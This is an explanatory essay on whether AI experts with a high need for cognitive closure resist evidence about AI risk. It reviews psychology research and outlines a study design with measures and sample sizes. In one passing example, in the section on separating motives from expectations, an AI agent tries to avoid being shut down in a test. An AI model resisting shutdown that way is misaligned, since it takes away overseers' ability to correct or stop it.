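Tetlock's questionnaire can't isolate need for closure, because it combined that trait with a liking for simple theories. A physicist might love simple theories and still be comfortable with an open question. Even if need for closure did make forecasts less accurate, that wouldn't show that it predicts polarisation, since experts who all believe the same bad theory can be wrong without being polarised.

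The forecasts also covered a much shorter period. The project lasted almost 20 years and could only score forecasts that came due within that time, which is less than a quarter of the time from the 2022 AI tournament to 2100. Hedgehogs did badly partly because they expected too much change in a world that usually stayed much the same. Foxes might therefore lose some of their advantage when forecasting a technology that keeps improving faster than expected, as the superforecasters in that tournament did on AI benchmarks.

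Public debate may also overstate how many AI experts think like hedgehogs. In Tetlock's data, better-known experts tended to be slightly less accurate. If journalists prefer people with one big idea and no doubts, the famous experts with the highest and lowest p(doom) estimates could be more rigid than their colleagues. A few interviews aren't enough to tell whether they are, because someone who gives a simple argument in public may consider many others in private.

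### Defences after a failed prediction

In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock examined how experts respond to close-call counterfactuals, which are claims that history almost went another way. Experts in one study tended to reject such claims when the claims undermined their own explanation of the past. For example, someone who believes that deep forces decided an outcome would tend to resist the claim that a small accident could have reversed it.

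In another study, experts whose forecasts had failed readily accepted close calls that protected them, arguing that the event they had predicted nearly happened, so they had been almost right. Experts who scored high on a combined measure of need for closure and preference for simplicity were especially likely to use both defences. This supports the idea of freezing more directly than forecasting accuracy does, because the same people chose whichever view of history left their opinions intact.

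A near miss can be good evidence, and it would be foolish to ignore an AI system that almost caused a disaster. The experts' behaviour looks defensive because they were selective. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they often asked for credit for their own near misses, but almost none said that other people deserved credit for theirs.

Some experts said they had made "the right mistake", because it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this, but hedgehogs still did worse. People often make the same defence in the debate about AI. A person may reasonably call for precautions against a danger they consider unlikely, but the case for precautions doesn't make a forecast of 50% accurate if the person really believed 5%.

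Hedgehogs also complained that the questions covered too short a period for the trends they believed in to show. A forecaster who predicts that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 can say the same for the rest of the century, as can one who predicts that AI companies will always regain control in the end, and either may be right.

These defences suggest a way to look for freezing in the AI debate. After an incident that causes little damage, a worried forecaster may say that it nearly became a catastrophe, and a sceptic may say that it never could have. Either claim can follow from sensible background assumptions, so a more revealing test would be whether a forecaster applies the same standard to near misses that favour the other side.

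### Mixed evidence about vaccines and e-cigarettes

Few experiments have tested whether need for closure makes people with opposing views move apart, but one by Nan and Daily supports the idea. They showed college students blogs for and against the HPV vaccine, which protects against a virus that can cause cancer. *Will E-Cigarette Modified Risk Messages with a Nicotine Warning Polarize Smokers’ Beliefs* (Yang, Barbati and Choi, 2021) reports the results. Among students with a high need for closure, but not among the others, those who already thought vaccines were effective ended up with more faith in the HPV vaccine, and those who doubted vaccines ended up with less.

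Yang and colleagues expected to find the same with e-cigarettes. They recruited 761 American adults, nearly all current smokers, and asked how far they agreed that switching completely to e-cigarettes would reduce their health risks. Some participants then saw three messages that encouraged smokers to switch, each with a warning that nicotine is addictive. The others saw advertisements for bottled water. Everyone then answered the same questions again on a nine-point scale.

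The table shows the estimated effect of the e-cigarette messages compared with the water advertisements. "High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

| Need for closure | Belief in the benefits of switching beforehand | Effect of the messages on that belief | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | +0.36 | Yes |
| Low | High | −0.07 | No |
| High | Low | +0.14 | No |
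| High | High | +0.09 | No |

Neither smokers with a low need for closure nor those with a high need polarised. Among those with a low need, the doubters moved towards the believers, so the gap between them narrowed. Those with a high need hardly moved, so the gap stayed much the same. The theory predicts this if freezing means resisting all new information, but not if it means resisting only unwelcome information.

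Need for closure had very little effect on how people responded to the messages. The effect size was 0.06 on the correlation scale, which accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in answers. The effect was also in the opposite direction to what the researchers had predicted.

The way the messages were presented may explain why the two experiments had different results. The HPV blogs had the same length and design, so the students saw a balanced argument. The e-cigarette messages were long and colourful, but the warning beside them was only two sentences. Yang and colleagues suggest that smokers may not have seen the two as conflicting. Smokers may also have welcomed permission to keep using nicotine, and those who already believed in switching had less room to become more convinced.

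A balanced exchange about AI risk, such as a debate between LeCun and Yampolskiy, would be more like the HPV blogs, while a company's announcement of a powerful model with a short safety notice would be more like the e-cigarette messages. One experiment of each kind isn't enough to tell how AI experts would respond to either.

### When closure leads people to look further

Strojny, Kossowska and Strojny (2016), in *Search for Expectancy-Inconsistent Information Reduces Uncertainty Better*, found that people who want closure sometimes seek out information that might contradict them, although the theory is often taken to mean that they avoid it.

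In the first experiment, 65 Polish high school students imagined meeting someone who seemed dishonest, then rated how useful each of 15 questions would be for finding out whether the person really was. Some questions fitted the first impression, such as whether the person had cheated in an exam, and others went against it, such as whether the person had returned money found in the street. Some students also had to keep a string of eight characters in mind throughout the task.

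Among students with nothing to memorise, those with a higher need for closure had a stronger relative preference for questions that went against the first impression. Among those who had to remember the characters, the relationship reversed. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment that used fragments of information instead of questions.

Strojny and colleagues propose that an unanswered question is itself a source of uncertainty. People who doubt their opinion can get rid of the doubt by checking, provided they have the energy to deal with the answer. If they don't, it is easier to stay with information that fits their opinion. The sample was small and almost entirely female, and the students had no long-held opinion to defend.

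The result makes it harder to judge AI experts by what they read. A sceptic who carefully studies the AI safety literature may be open to changing their mind, or may want to dispose of an irritating objection. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration studied the case for concern at length, but we can't infer from this how strong their need for closure was. Tired forecasters may also search for information differently from rested ones with the same personalities.

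People also need to be able to reach closure. Kossowska and colleagues tested this with stereotypes about Roma in an online survey of 519 young Poles. They measured need for closure and the "ability to achieve closure", roughly how well people think they can use their existing beliefs to form a judgement. Need for closure was associated with stronger negative stereotypes among people who scored high on this ability, but had no clear relationship with stereotypes among those who scored low.

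Kossowska and colleagues also report that need for closure was associated with more positive attitudes to Roma when the ability was low. The size of that effect doesn't match the coefficients in their regression table, so the result for stereotypes is more reliable.

AI experts already have many ideas they can use to settle a question. If the Polish result applies, need for closure might affect them more than it affects newcomers, who may want an answer but not know how to reach one. Those newcomers might read more as a result. This partly conflicts with the simple prediction that newcomers will seize on the first argument they hear, and the conflict may depend on how easy that argument is to follow.

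### Fear of being wrong

Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, asked a representative sample of 3,025 Italians to judge whether news headlines were real or fake. Each person saw six headlines about vaccines, climate change or the war in Ukraine. People with a low need for closure, meaning a weak desire for firm answers, were more susceptible to the fake headlines. Many scholars had expected the opposite.

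One possible reason is fear of invalidity, the worry that a mistake will have bad consequences. People who hate uncertainty may also hate being caught in a mistake, and having to spot fake headlines reminds them that they could be. They may then take more care than people who don't mind being wrong. The survey didn't test this explanation directly, and telling real headlines from fake ones is a different task from revising an opinion.

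If the explanation is right, the effect of the trait could depend on how researchers ask AI experts for forecasts. In a tournament with scores and prizes, an expert with a high need for closure might check everything twice. The same person might seize on a round number when a journalist asks about extinction, because nobody can check the answer for decades. Need for closure would then do the most harm to long-range risk estimates, but no one has compared the two settings.

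### Rival traits

Even if some AI experts prove unusually resistant to new arguments, another trait may predict this better than need for closure does. The strongest candidate is actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and weigh it fairly. It isn't simply the opposite of need for closure, because a person can dislike uncertainty and still believe they ought to look for such evidence.

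*The Role of Actively Open-Minded Thinking in Information Acquisition, Accuracy, and Calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) reports three studies in which participants estimated uncertain quantities and could often choose how much information to collect first. More actively open-minded participants collected more information and gave more accurate answers. Neither need for cognition (enjoyment of thinking) nor persistence predicted accuracy in these studies.

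Better forecasts don't guarantee less polarisation. Kahan and Corbin's *A Note on the Perverse Effects of Actively Open-Minded Thinking on Climate-Change Polarization* (2016) found that American liberals and conservatives who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking were further apart on whether humans are causing climate change. Like Kahan's earlier surveys, this one measured disagreement at a single point in time, and the gap could reflect what people had read over many years. The result still counts against using actively open-minded thinking as a simple predictor of who will avoid polarisation.

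Need for closure may also have different effects on different tasks. Collecting more information helps when someone is estimating a quantity they can look up. When each side has its own experts, blogs and statistics, a curious person can read for years and find mostly support for the view they started with. Much of the public material on AI risk is divided in this way.

Intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong, has a closer link to hostility between groups. In *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale*, McMurtrie, Philipp and colleagues (2024) measured how much Americans disliked and avoided their political opponents. People who scored higher tended to have a higher need for closure, stronger group identities and less intellectual humility.

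That kind of polarisation is about feelings. Groups can come to detest each other while their opinions stay moderate and stable, and two researchers with very different risk estimates can be good friends. McMurtrie and colleagues' result suggests that need for closure might predict which AI experts regard the other camp as dishonest or stupid. It provides little evidence about whether their estimates will move apart, and a single survey can't show whether a personality trait causes hostility or whether years of hostility make people less humble.

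There is much less evidence on openness and conscientiousness, two of the five broad traits that standard personality tests measure. Open people are curious and enjoy unusual ideas, so they could be more willing to take stories about superintelligence seriously. That would raise their risk estimates without making them more extreme in both directions. They could also be more willing to hear an unusual argument that everything will be fine.

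Conscientious people are careful and organised, so they might read everything they are given, including the parts they dislike. But a love of order is also part of what need-for-closure questionnaires measure. If a study found that conscientious experts were harder to persuade, researchers would have to work out whether thoroughness or need for closure was the reason.

Superforecasters are the only group in the AI risk debate whose thinking style researchers have studied closely. As a group they score well on actively open-minded thinking, which is partly why people expect them to revise their views when they should. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, they revised their forecasts of AI's effect on society more than the experts did. But in the adversarial collaboration, the median risk estimate of the sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, barely changed.

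An open-minded person could change their views when events surprised them and keep them when an argument failed to convince them. But superforecasters differ from the other groups in more than their thinking style. To find out whether any of these traits matters, researchers would have to compare people within the same group, such as safety researchers with a high or low need for closure, and see how much each person changed their views.

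## How can expertise, need for closure and belief movement be measured among AI experts?

To find out whether experts with a high need for closure resist evidence about AI risk, researchers would have to measure expertise, need for closure and changes of mind in the same people. The most convenient measures of all three can be misleading. People often misjudge how much they know, the original closure questionnaire partly measures ability, and the same change of mind can look large or small depending on the scale used.

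### Credentials and self-ratings

Surveys usually define an AI expert by job or publications, because researchers can look these up. The threshold can be low. Field invited people with a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role or a single accepted paper, and the academics who took part had a median of about five years' experience. Credentials are also a poor guide to which parts of the subject a person knows. Someone with 50 papers on computer vision may never have read one about AI safety. A well-informed safety researcher may have published nothing because their company doesn't allow it.

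Asking people to rate their own knowledge is even easier, but the ratings may have little to do with what they know. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared self-ratings with test scores among 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers. The test used multiple-choice questions about realistic situations. One asked which classroom task called for setting a chatbot's "temperature" high, which makes its output more varied. The correct answer was brainstorming new character designs for a game.

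The correlations between self-ratings and test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, so self-ratings accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in scores. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the teachers by their pattern of answers, they found a group of 43 who rated themselves highly but scored low, and a group of 59 who rated themselves low despite near-average scores. They also analysed teachers with and without previous AI training separately, and found a group that overestimated itself only among those with training.

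AI researchers may judge their own knowledge better than teachers do, but the same test couldn't show whether they do, because most researchers would probably get nearly everything right. The test was already too easy for 19 of the teachers.

### Invented terms

Familiarity lists like Field's are more specific than a general self-rating. But people can still claim to know a term well when they have only seen it in a headline, and Field's list contained no invented terms that would have exposed this.

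*The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes a questionnaire in which people rate their familiarity with 150 names, events and ideas from 0 to 6. Thirty of the items don't exist. The physical-science items include real terms such as "photon" and "plate tectonics" alongside invented ones such as "cholarine" and "plates of parallax".

The overclaiming technique asks people which terms they know from a list that mixes real terms with invented ones. People who claim to know only the real terms are probably knowledgeable, while those who claim to know both kinds are either exaggerating or easily fooled by familiar-sounding phrases. *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique* (Paulhus and Harms, 2004) uses these answers to calculate two scores. In the simpler of its two methods, accuracy is the share of real terms a person claims to know minus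 the share of invented ones, and the person's general tendency to claim knowledge is the sum of the two shares.

The table applies this method to three imaginary AI researchers.

| Researcher | Real terms claimed | Invented terms claimed | Accuracy | Tendency to claim knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 30 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Overclaimer | 36 of 40 | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
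| Honest newcomer | 10 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An ordinary familiarity list would rank the overclaimer first. On accuracy, the overclaimer is barely ahead of the newcomer.

In a preliminary study of 44 students, accuracy correlated at 0.48 with IQ scores, and the tendency to claim knowledge correlated at 0.40 with how knowledgeable students thought they were. Both scores were fairly stable over eight weeks, with retest correlations of 0.76 and 0.80. Paulhus and Harms later found that accuracy still predicted tested ability when they warned people that some terms were invented, and when people completed the list at home. This is encouraging because AI experts would probably answer online and might well realise that some terms are invented, although they could look the terms up.

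Knowing a lot and feeling knowledgeable seem to have opposite effects on overclaiming. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* reports that people who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of invented financial concepts, whatever their actual knowledge. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, combined 17 of their own studies and found that people who really knew more about a subject were less likely to overclaim. This protection was modest and was strongest among people who considered themselves experts. The paper also found support in comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, but it didn't include AI researchers.

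Overclaiming knowledge could also help explain extreme views. Drummond and Fischhoff suggested that education may raise people's confidence faster than their knowledge. If that happens in AI, researchers who claim to know invented terms should hold more extreme views than equally knowledgeable colleagues who don't.

*Vocabulary overclaiming* identifies two weaknesses of these lists. People may claim an invented term because it closely resembles a real one, and the lists don't check whether people understand the real terms they claim. The first problem is worse in AI, where researchers constantly coin new terms. A plausible invented term such as "orthogonal reward folding" could appear in a published paper by the time the survey goes out. Those running the survey would need to search for each invented term before and after it, and drop any that had come into use.

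### Different kinds of expertise

Researchers can deal with the other weakness by testing what people know without rewarding a particular view of the risk. For example, they could ask what "instrumental convergence" means, but not whether advanced AI will seek power, because that would measure opinion. If they scored worried answers to the second question as correct, knowledgeable people would seem more worried even if they weren't. Sceptics and safety researchers could write the questions together and leave out any whose answers they dispute.

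The questions should also test more than vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues warn that highly technical questions may measure whether teachers know the jargon rather than whether they can use AI well.

Machine-learning knowledge and safety knowledge need separate scores. An engineer who scores 90 out of 100 on machine learning and 30 on safety has the same total as a safety researcher who scores 50 and 70, so a combined score would hide the difference most likely to matter. In Field's survey, the most concerned participants knew more about safety and slightly less about machine learning, and adding the scores could hide both patterns.

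Understanding the opposing case is another separate skill. The researchers in the adversarial collaboration graded participants' understanding themselves. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the project noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out that group's own first point, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

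A stricter method would be to ask people in each camp to describe both their own view and the other camp's, then have each camp guess which descriptions of its view its own members wrote. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this an ideological Turing test. A sceptic would pass if safety researchers couldn't tell the sceptic's account of their position from a colleague's.

A numerical version could build on Reciprocal Scoring, in which Karger and colleagues propose randomly assigning accurate forecasters to teams and asking each team to predict the other's median forecast. Researchers could instead ask each camp to predict the opposing camp's median. Sceptics and worried forecasters who assumed that everyone thinks alike would then make equally large errors, so the larger camp would have no advantage. Karger and colleagues advise trusting measures of this kind only if they reduce noise or bias,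 or help to predict real outcomes.

Researchers should also score forecasting skill separately, using short-range AI questions whose answers are now known. Someone can know a lot about how AI systems work and still be bad at predicting what those systems will do next year. Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration will have answers in 2030, when researchers can compare the two camps' forecasts.

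### The need-for-closure scale

Researchers sometimes infer people's traits from their behaviour. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics in its project spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and were very communicative by email, and suggested that they might be more conscientious. But most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who may have earned that title partly by being diligent, so their behaviour is weak evidence about sceptics in general. Some early reviewers also suspected that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences.

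Webster and Kruglanski introduced the standard questionnaire for need for closure in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (1994). Its 42 items cover five aspects: desire for predictability, preference for order and structure, discomfort with ambiguity, decisiveness and closed-mindedness. *A general survey measure of the need for closure* (Rinke, 2014) lists the original as having 41 items, and a computerised version of the revised scale (Borchert, 2026) also has 41. Researchers who compare studies should therefore use each person's average score per item instead of their total.

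Webster and Kruglanski treated the five aspects as signs of one underlying trait. *Rethinking the need and ability to achieve cognitive structure* combined their scale with several similar ones and found only partial support for the five aspects. Individual items didn't group together as Webster and Kruglanski had proposed.

The decisiveness items are the most problematic part of the need for closure scale. The original items ask about behaviour such as making important decisions quickly and confidently, which may reflect skill at making decisions rather than a need to settle questions. Roets and Van Hiel wrote new items that focused on the wish to decide. These predicted how readily people seized on an answer, even after controlling for ability, while the original decisiveness items did not. The new items also made the whole scale more consistent with a single trait.

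This problem would be especially serious in a study of experts. An outstanding researcher might score high on the original decisiveness items because they solve problems quickly. The study could then find that experts have a high need for closure when the need for closure score was partly a second measure of expertise.

In 2011, Roets and Van Hiel published a 15-item version of the need for closure scale, with three items for each aspect, including the new decisiveness items. This is probably the best choice for busy experts. Rinke proposes a five-item version for surveys of the general population. Shorter scales are less reliable because an odd answer to one item has more effect on the score. If the 15-item scale had a reliability of 0.85 (where 1 means no random error), five similar items would have a reliability of only about 0.65.

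Kruglanski and Webster explain that need for closure is partly a temporary state, so people should fill in the questionnaire before they see any evidence about AI, ideally on a different day and without a deadline. Repeating the questionnaire a few weeks later would show how much each person's score varies.

Researchers could also study temporary need for closure by giving randomly chosen experts a tight deadline. This would be better evidence that need for closure causes resistance to new information than comparing experts by personality, which can't be randomly assigned. But a deadline also leaves people less time to think, which could produce the same result.

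AI experts may also be too similar in their need for closure for the questionnaire to be very informative. Webster and Kruglanski checked their scale partly by comparing groups they expected to differ in need for closure. People who have all chosen research, where questions stay open for years, may differ much less. Suppose need for closure has a correlation of 0.30 with resistance to evidence in the general population, but scores are half as spread out among AI experts. The correlation among experts would then be about 0.16, even if the trait had the same effect on them. Researchers would need about 320 people to detect it reliably, instead of 85. A weak correlation among experts might therefore mean only that their scores are close together.

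### Measuring changes of mind

The result of the adversarial collaboration depends heavily on whether belief movement is measured in probabilities or log-odds. The table shows the median estimates of the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, with log-odds in brackets.

| | Start | End | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% (−6.91) | 0.12% (−6.72) | +0.02 | +0.18 |
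| Concerned group | 25% (−1.10) | 20% (−1.39) | −5 | −0.29 |
| Gap between them | 24.90 points (5.81) | 19.88 points (5.34) | −5.02, or 20% | −0.47, or 8% |

The concerned group accounts for almost all the belief movement when it is measured in percentage points. The sceptics account for nearly two-fifths of it when it is measured in log-odds, although their median rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

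Percentage points are more useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, because the expected benefit depends on the probability itself. Log-odds are better for studying how people respond to evidence.

Log-odds can exaggerate changes that mean very little. The lowest estimate among the sceptics rose from one in a billion to one in a million over the project. That is a change of 6.9 in log-odds, more than the gap between the two groups' medians. Few people can tell such small probabilities apart, so the change may not reflect a shift in belief.

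Averaging makes this problem worse. A single tiny estimate can dominate the mean if researchers convert estimates to log-odds before averaging, while high estimates dominate if they average the percentages first. When the percentages were averaged first, the gap between the two groups shrank by 16% in percentage points but by only 2% in log-odds, because the sceptics' mean fell while their median rose.

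Researchers should therefore report both scales and decide in advance how to treat very small probabilities. They might count any answer below 0.01% as 0.01%, then check whether a different limit would change the conclusion. Karger and colleagues also suggest letting forecasters practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds before asking them about real risks.

Multiple-choice answers avoid implausible precision but can hide real changes. The lowest option in the survey by Kestin and Soares was "under 5%". A sceptic whose estimate fell from 4% to 0.01% would have chosen that option both times and been counted as unchanged.

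### Too much movement, or too little

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test of how much an unbiased forecaster's estimate should move. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, p. They measure uncertainty as p(1−p), which is highest at 50% and zero when someone is certain either way. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

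Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of some event at 10% and is about to read a report. There is a one-in-three chance that the report will raise their estimate to 30%, and a two-in-three chance that it will lower it to 0%. The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 10%, as Bayes' rule requires.

Expected movement: 1/3 × 0.2² + 2/3 × 0.1² = 0.02

Expected fall in uncertainty: 0.1 × 0.9 − (1/3 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0) = 0.02

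Expected belief movement and expected uncertainty reduction are equal for any report. If p₀ is the present estimate and p₁ is the next one, both equal the expected value of p₁² minus p₀², because a Bayesian's expected next estimate is the present one. The same is true of every later change, and therefore of the total.

Now suppose the forecaster goes from 10% to 30% after an alarming report and back to 10% a month later. The movement is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, but the fall in uncertainty is zero because the forecaster ends at the original estimate. A forecaster who often does this is probably overreacting to news. The opposite pattern is to go from 50% to 90% in forty steps of one percentage point. Uncertainty then falls by 0.16, but the movement is only 0.004 because the forecaster responds so little at each step.

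A single path of beliefs doesn't prove bias, because a Bayesian may go from 10% to 30% and back after seeing an alarming report that later turns out to be wrong. The test needs many questions or many forecasters, preferably on subjects that don't all depend on the same news. Random variation in people's answers can also look like overreaction. If someone's reported estimate typically varies randomly by three percentage points, that variation adds about 0.0018 to the expected movement with each revision.

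The test has a serious weakness for studying closed-minded experts. Someone who says 10% every month for ten years shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty. The two are equal, so this person passes, whether they have considered every new report or ignored them all.

Belief movement is easier to test on questions with known answers, because researchers can count the outcome as a final move to 0% or 100%. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to each of many events and never changes it. If 10% of the events happen, the average final movement is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, which equals the fall in uncertainty. If 40% happen, the average movement is 0.33 but the fall in uncertainty is still 0.09, so the person fails the test. Researchers can't do this for human extinction by 2100, but they could for the same expert's forecasts of AI benchmarks or accidents.

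The test also barely registers changes between very small probabilities. A sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 1% raises their estimate tenfold, but adds only 0.00008 to the movement. Replacing percentages with log-odds wouldn't solve this, because the equality between movement and uncertainty holds only for probabilities.

### Separating motives from expectations

A forecaster can fail the movement test without wanting a particular answer. To detect motivated reasoning, researchers must separate what people want to be true from what they already expect. This is difficult because people often have good reasons to distrust unexpected evidence. The economist Michael Thaler found a way to separate the two in *The Fake News Effect*.

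Thaler's participants first answered a factual question with their median guess, the number they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the truth was above their guess, or that it was below. The message came from either a source that always told the truth or one that never did, and participants had to judge which.

A message like this gives an unbiased person no information about the source. If the truth is equally likely to be above or below the person's guess, a truthful source is equally likely to give either message, and so is a false one. Even strong prior beliefs therefore can't justify trusting one message more than the other. Thaler found that Americans put more trust in messages that suited their politics, on subjects including immigration, crime and gun laws.

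To adapt this to AI experts, researchers would need facts that the experts care about but don't know. One might come from an unpublished test of how often an AI agent tried to avoid being shut down. Suppose an expert's median guess is that it did so in 20% of runs. The expert then receives a message that the true figure is above 20%, and estimates the probability that the source is truthful. The unbiased answer is 50%. Because researchers know the true figure, they can also pay experts for accurate judgements.

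The method depends on the expert's guess being their real median. If an expert writes 20% because it is a round number, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the truth is higher, they should judge a message that it is higher to be 60% likely to be true. Researchers could ask directly whether the expert thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below their guess. They should also include neutral questions, such as how many words an AI company's manual contains, to see whether the expert tends to believe "above" messages whatever the topic.

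It is hard to predict which message an AI expert would prefer, because experts may want both good news and to be right. A sceptic would probably be pleased on both counts to learn that the agent rarely avoided shutdown. For a safety researcher, the two motives conflict, since a low figure is good news for humanity but a high one supports the researcher's warnings. If hope has more influence, both groups should put more trust in the message that says "below". If people mainly want to be right, sceptics should trust "below" and safety researchers "above", so only this motive would push the two groups apart.

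If an expert judged a shutdown test in a biased way, this would show that their wishes affect how they judge some evidence about AI, which researchers haven't yet established. It wouldn't prove that the expert's estimate of extinction risk is biased too.

Researchers can also check whether people apply the same standards to different subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps than the sceptics did. One reader objected that this is a general difference in outlook only if the concerned participants also trust such arguments on other subjects. Otherwise, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Researchers could test this by giving both groups equally long arguments about economics or pandemics.

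### A study of experts

A study could combine these measures in four sessions.

| Time | What participants do |
|---|---|
| First session | Complete the 15-item closure scale, then give a first risk estimate and take the knowledge tests, including a list with invented terms |
| Two weeks later | Give a second risk estimate and judge sources in Thaler's way |
| One week after that | Read evidence about AI, rate its quality and give a third estimate |
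| Two months after that | Give a final estimate |

The worrying and reassuring evidence should be equally strong. Each participant would read one report of each kind, in random order. Researchers could prepare two versions of each report, with the same methods but opposite results. Half the participants would see the worrying result from one method and the reassuring result from the other, and the rest would see the reverse. If people rated a method as worse when they disliked its result, the method itself couldn't explain the difference.

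Experts would probably recognise invented studies, and deceiving them about a real danger would be hard to justify. Researchers could openly present the reports as hypothetical, but people are not very good at predicting their own reactions. Real unpublished results would be more convincing but much harder to match. All of these designs need a randomly chosen comparison group that reads about something unrelated, and the adversarial collaboration had no such group.

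The main analysis would ask how expertise and need for closure together predict how far a person's estimate moves:

Movement = a + b × expertise + c × closure + d × expertise × closure

The number d is the interaction, which measures how the effect of need for closure changes with expertise. If the closure theory is right that the trait makes newcomers easier to sway and experts harder to sway, c might be zero and d might be −0.2, with both scores measured in standard deviations from the average. Each extra standard deviation of need for closure would then increase movement by 0.2 among people one standard deviation below average in expertise, and reduce it by 0.2 among people one standard deviation above. A study that looked only at need for closure would find no effect.

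Researchers should run a second analysis that includes the direction of each change in belief, because resistance to evidence isn't the same as polarisation. A person who starts above a chosen reference point and moves up, or starts below it and moves down, has moved away from the other side.

### How many experts would it take?

Most existing studies of AI forecasters are too small for this. The table shows the weakest correlation that each sample would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level (80% power).

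| Sample | People | Weakest detectable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration | 22 | 0.57 |
| Field's survey | 111 | 0.26 |
| The 2022 tournament | 169 | 0.21 |

Personality traits rarely have a correlation with behaviour as high as 0.57, so testing need for closure in the collaboration would probably have revealed nothing. In Yang and colleagues' e-cigarette experiment, the effect of need for closure was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06, which a study would need almost 2,200 people to detect.

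Detecting an interaction usually takes a larger sample than detecting a simple correlation. Suppose need for closure has a correlation of 0.3 with belief movement among newcomers and zero among experts. Detecting the correlation among newcomers alone takes 85 people. Detecting the difference between the two groups' correlations takes about 167 people in each group, or 334 in total. If the correlation among experts were 0.15 instead of zero, the total would rise to about 1,260.

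Recruiting even 334 people would be difficult. Of the 129 people who completed Kestin and Soares's survey before the Harvard event, 40 (31%) did not complete the one afterwards. At that rate, researchers would have to start with about 484 people, and if only one in ten agreed to take part, as in Field's survey, they would have to invite about 4,840. It would be easier to add the 15-item scale to the next AI Impacts survey and invite the respondents to a follow-up. Asking each person to judge more reports would make the individual scores more reliable, but the study would still need a large sample.

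Dropout can bias the result as well as shrink the sample. If people who dislike opposing evidence leave halfway through, the remaining participants will look more open-minded than the original group was. Researchers should pay people to complete the final session even if they skip an earlier one, and check whether those who left differed in expertise, need for closure or first estimate. They could also recalculate the result as if everyone who left had kept their first estimate.

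Regression to the mean creates a false impression of agreement, which could hide real polarisation. Some people who give an extreme estimate on one day do so partly by chance, and will probably give a less extreme one next time. If people's estimates a few weeks apart have a correlation of 0.8, those whose first estimates are 2 log-odds above the average will be only about 1.6 above it the second time, without having learned anything.

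The adversarial collaboration offers a possible example of regression to the mean. Its sceptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, but by the start of the project one of them put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 3%. These are slightly different events, so regression to the mean may not explain the rise. To deal with this problem, participants in the proposed study would give two estimates before reading the evidence. Researchers could use the first to decide which side each person is on and the second as the baseline for measuring change. The comparison group would show how much estimates drift anyway.

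With so many measures, researchers could easily get a significant result by chance. Four expertise scores, five aspects of need for closure and two probability scales allow 40 tests. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level. Researchers should preregister their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They should specify one main measure of expertise, the reference point for polarisation, the treatment of very small estimates and the interaction they expect.

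A study should also state what would count as evidence against the theory. With 334 people, an observed correlation of zero between need for closure and belief movement would be compatible with a true correlation between about −0.11 and 0.11. If the experts' need-for-closure scores varied enough, that result would rule out need for closure as a major cause of their resistance to evidence, but not as a minor one.
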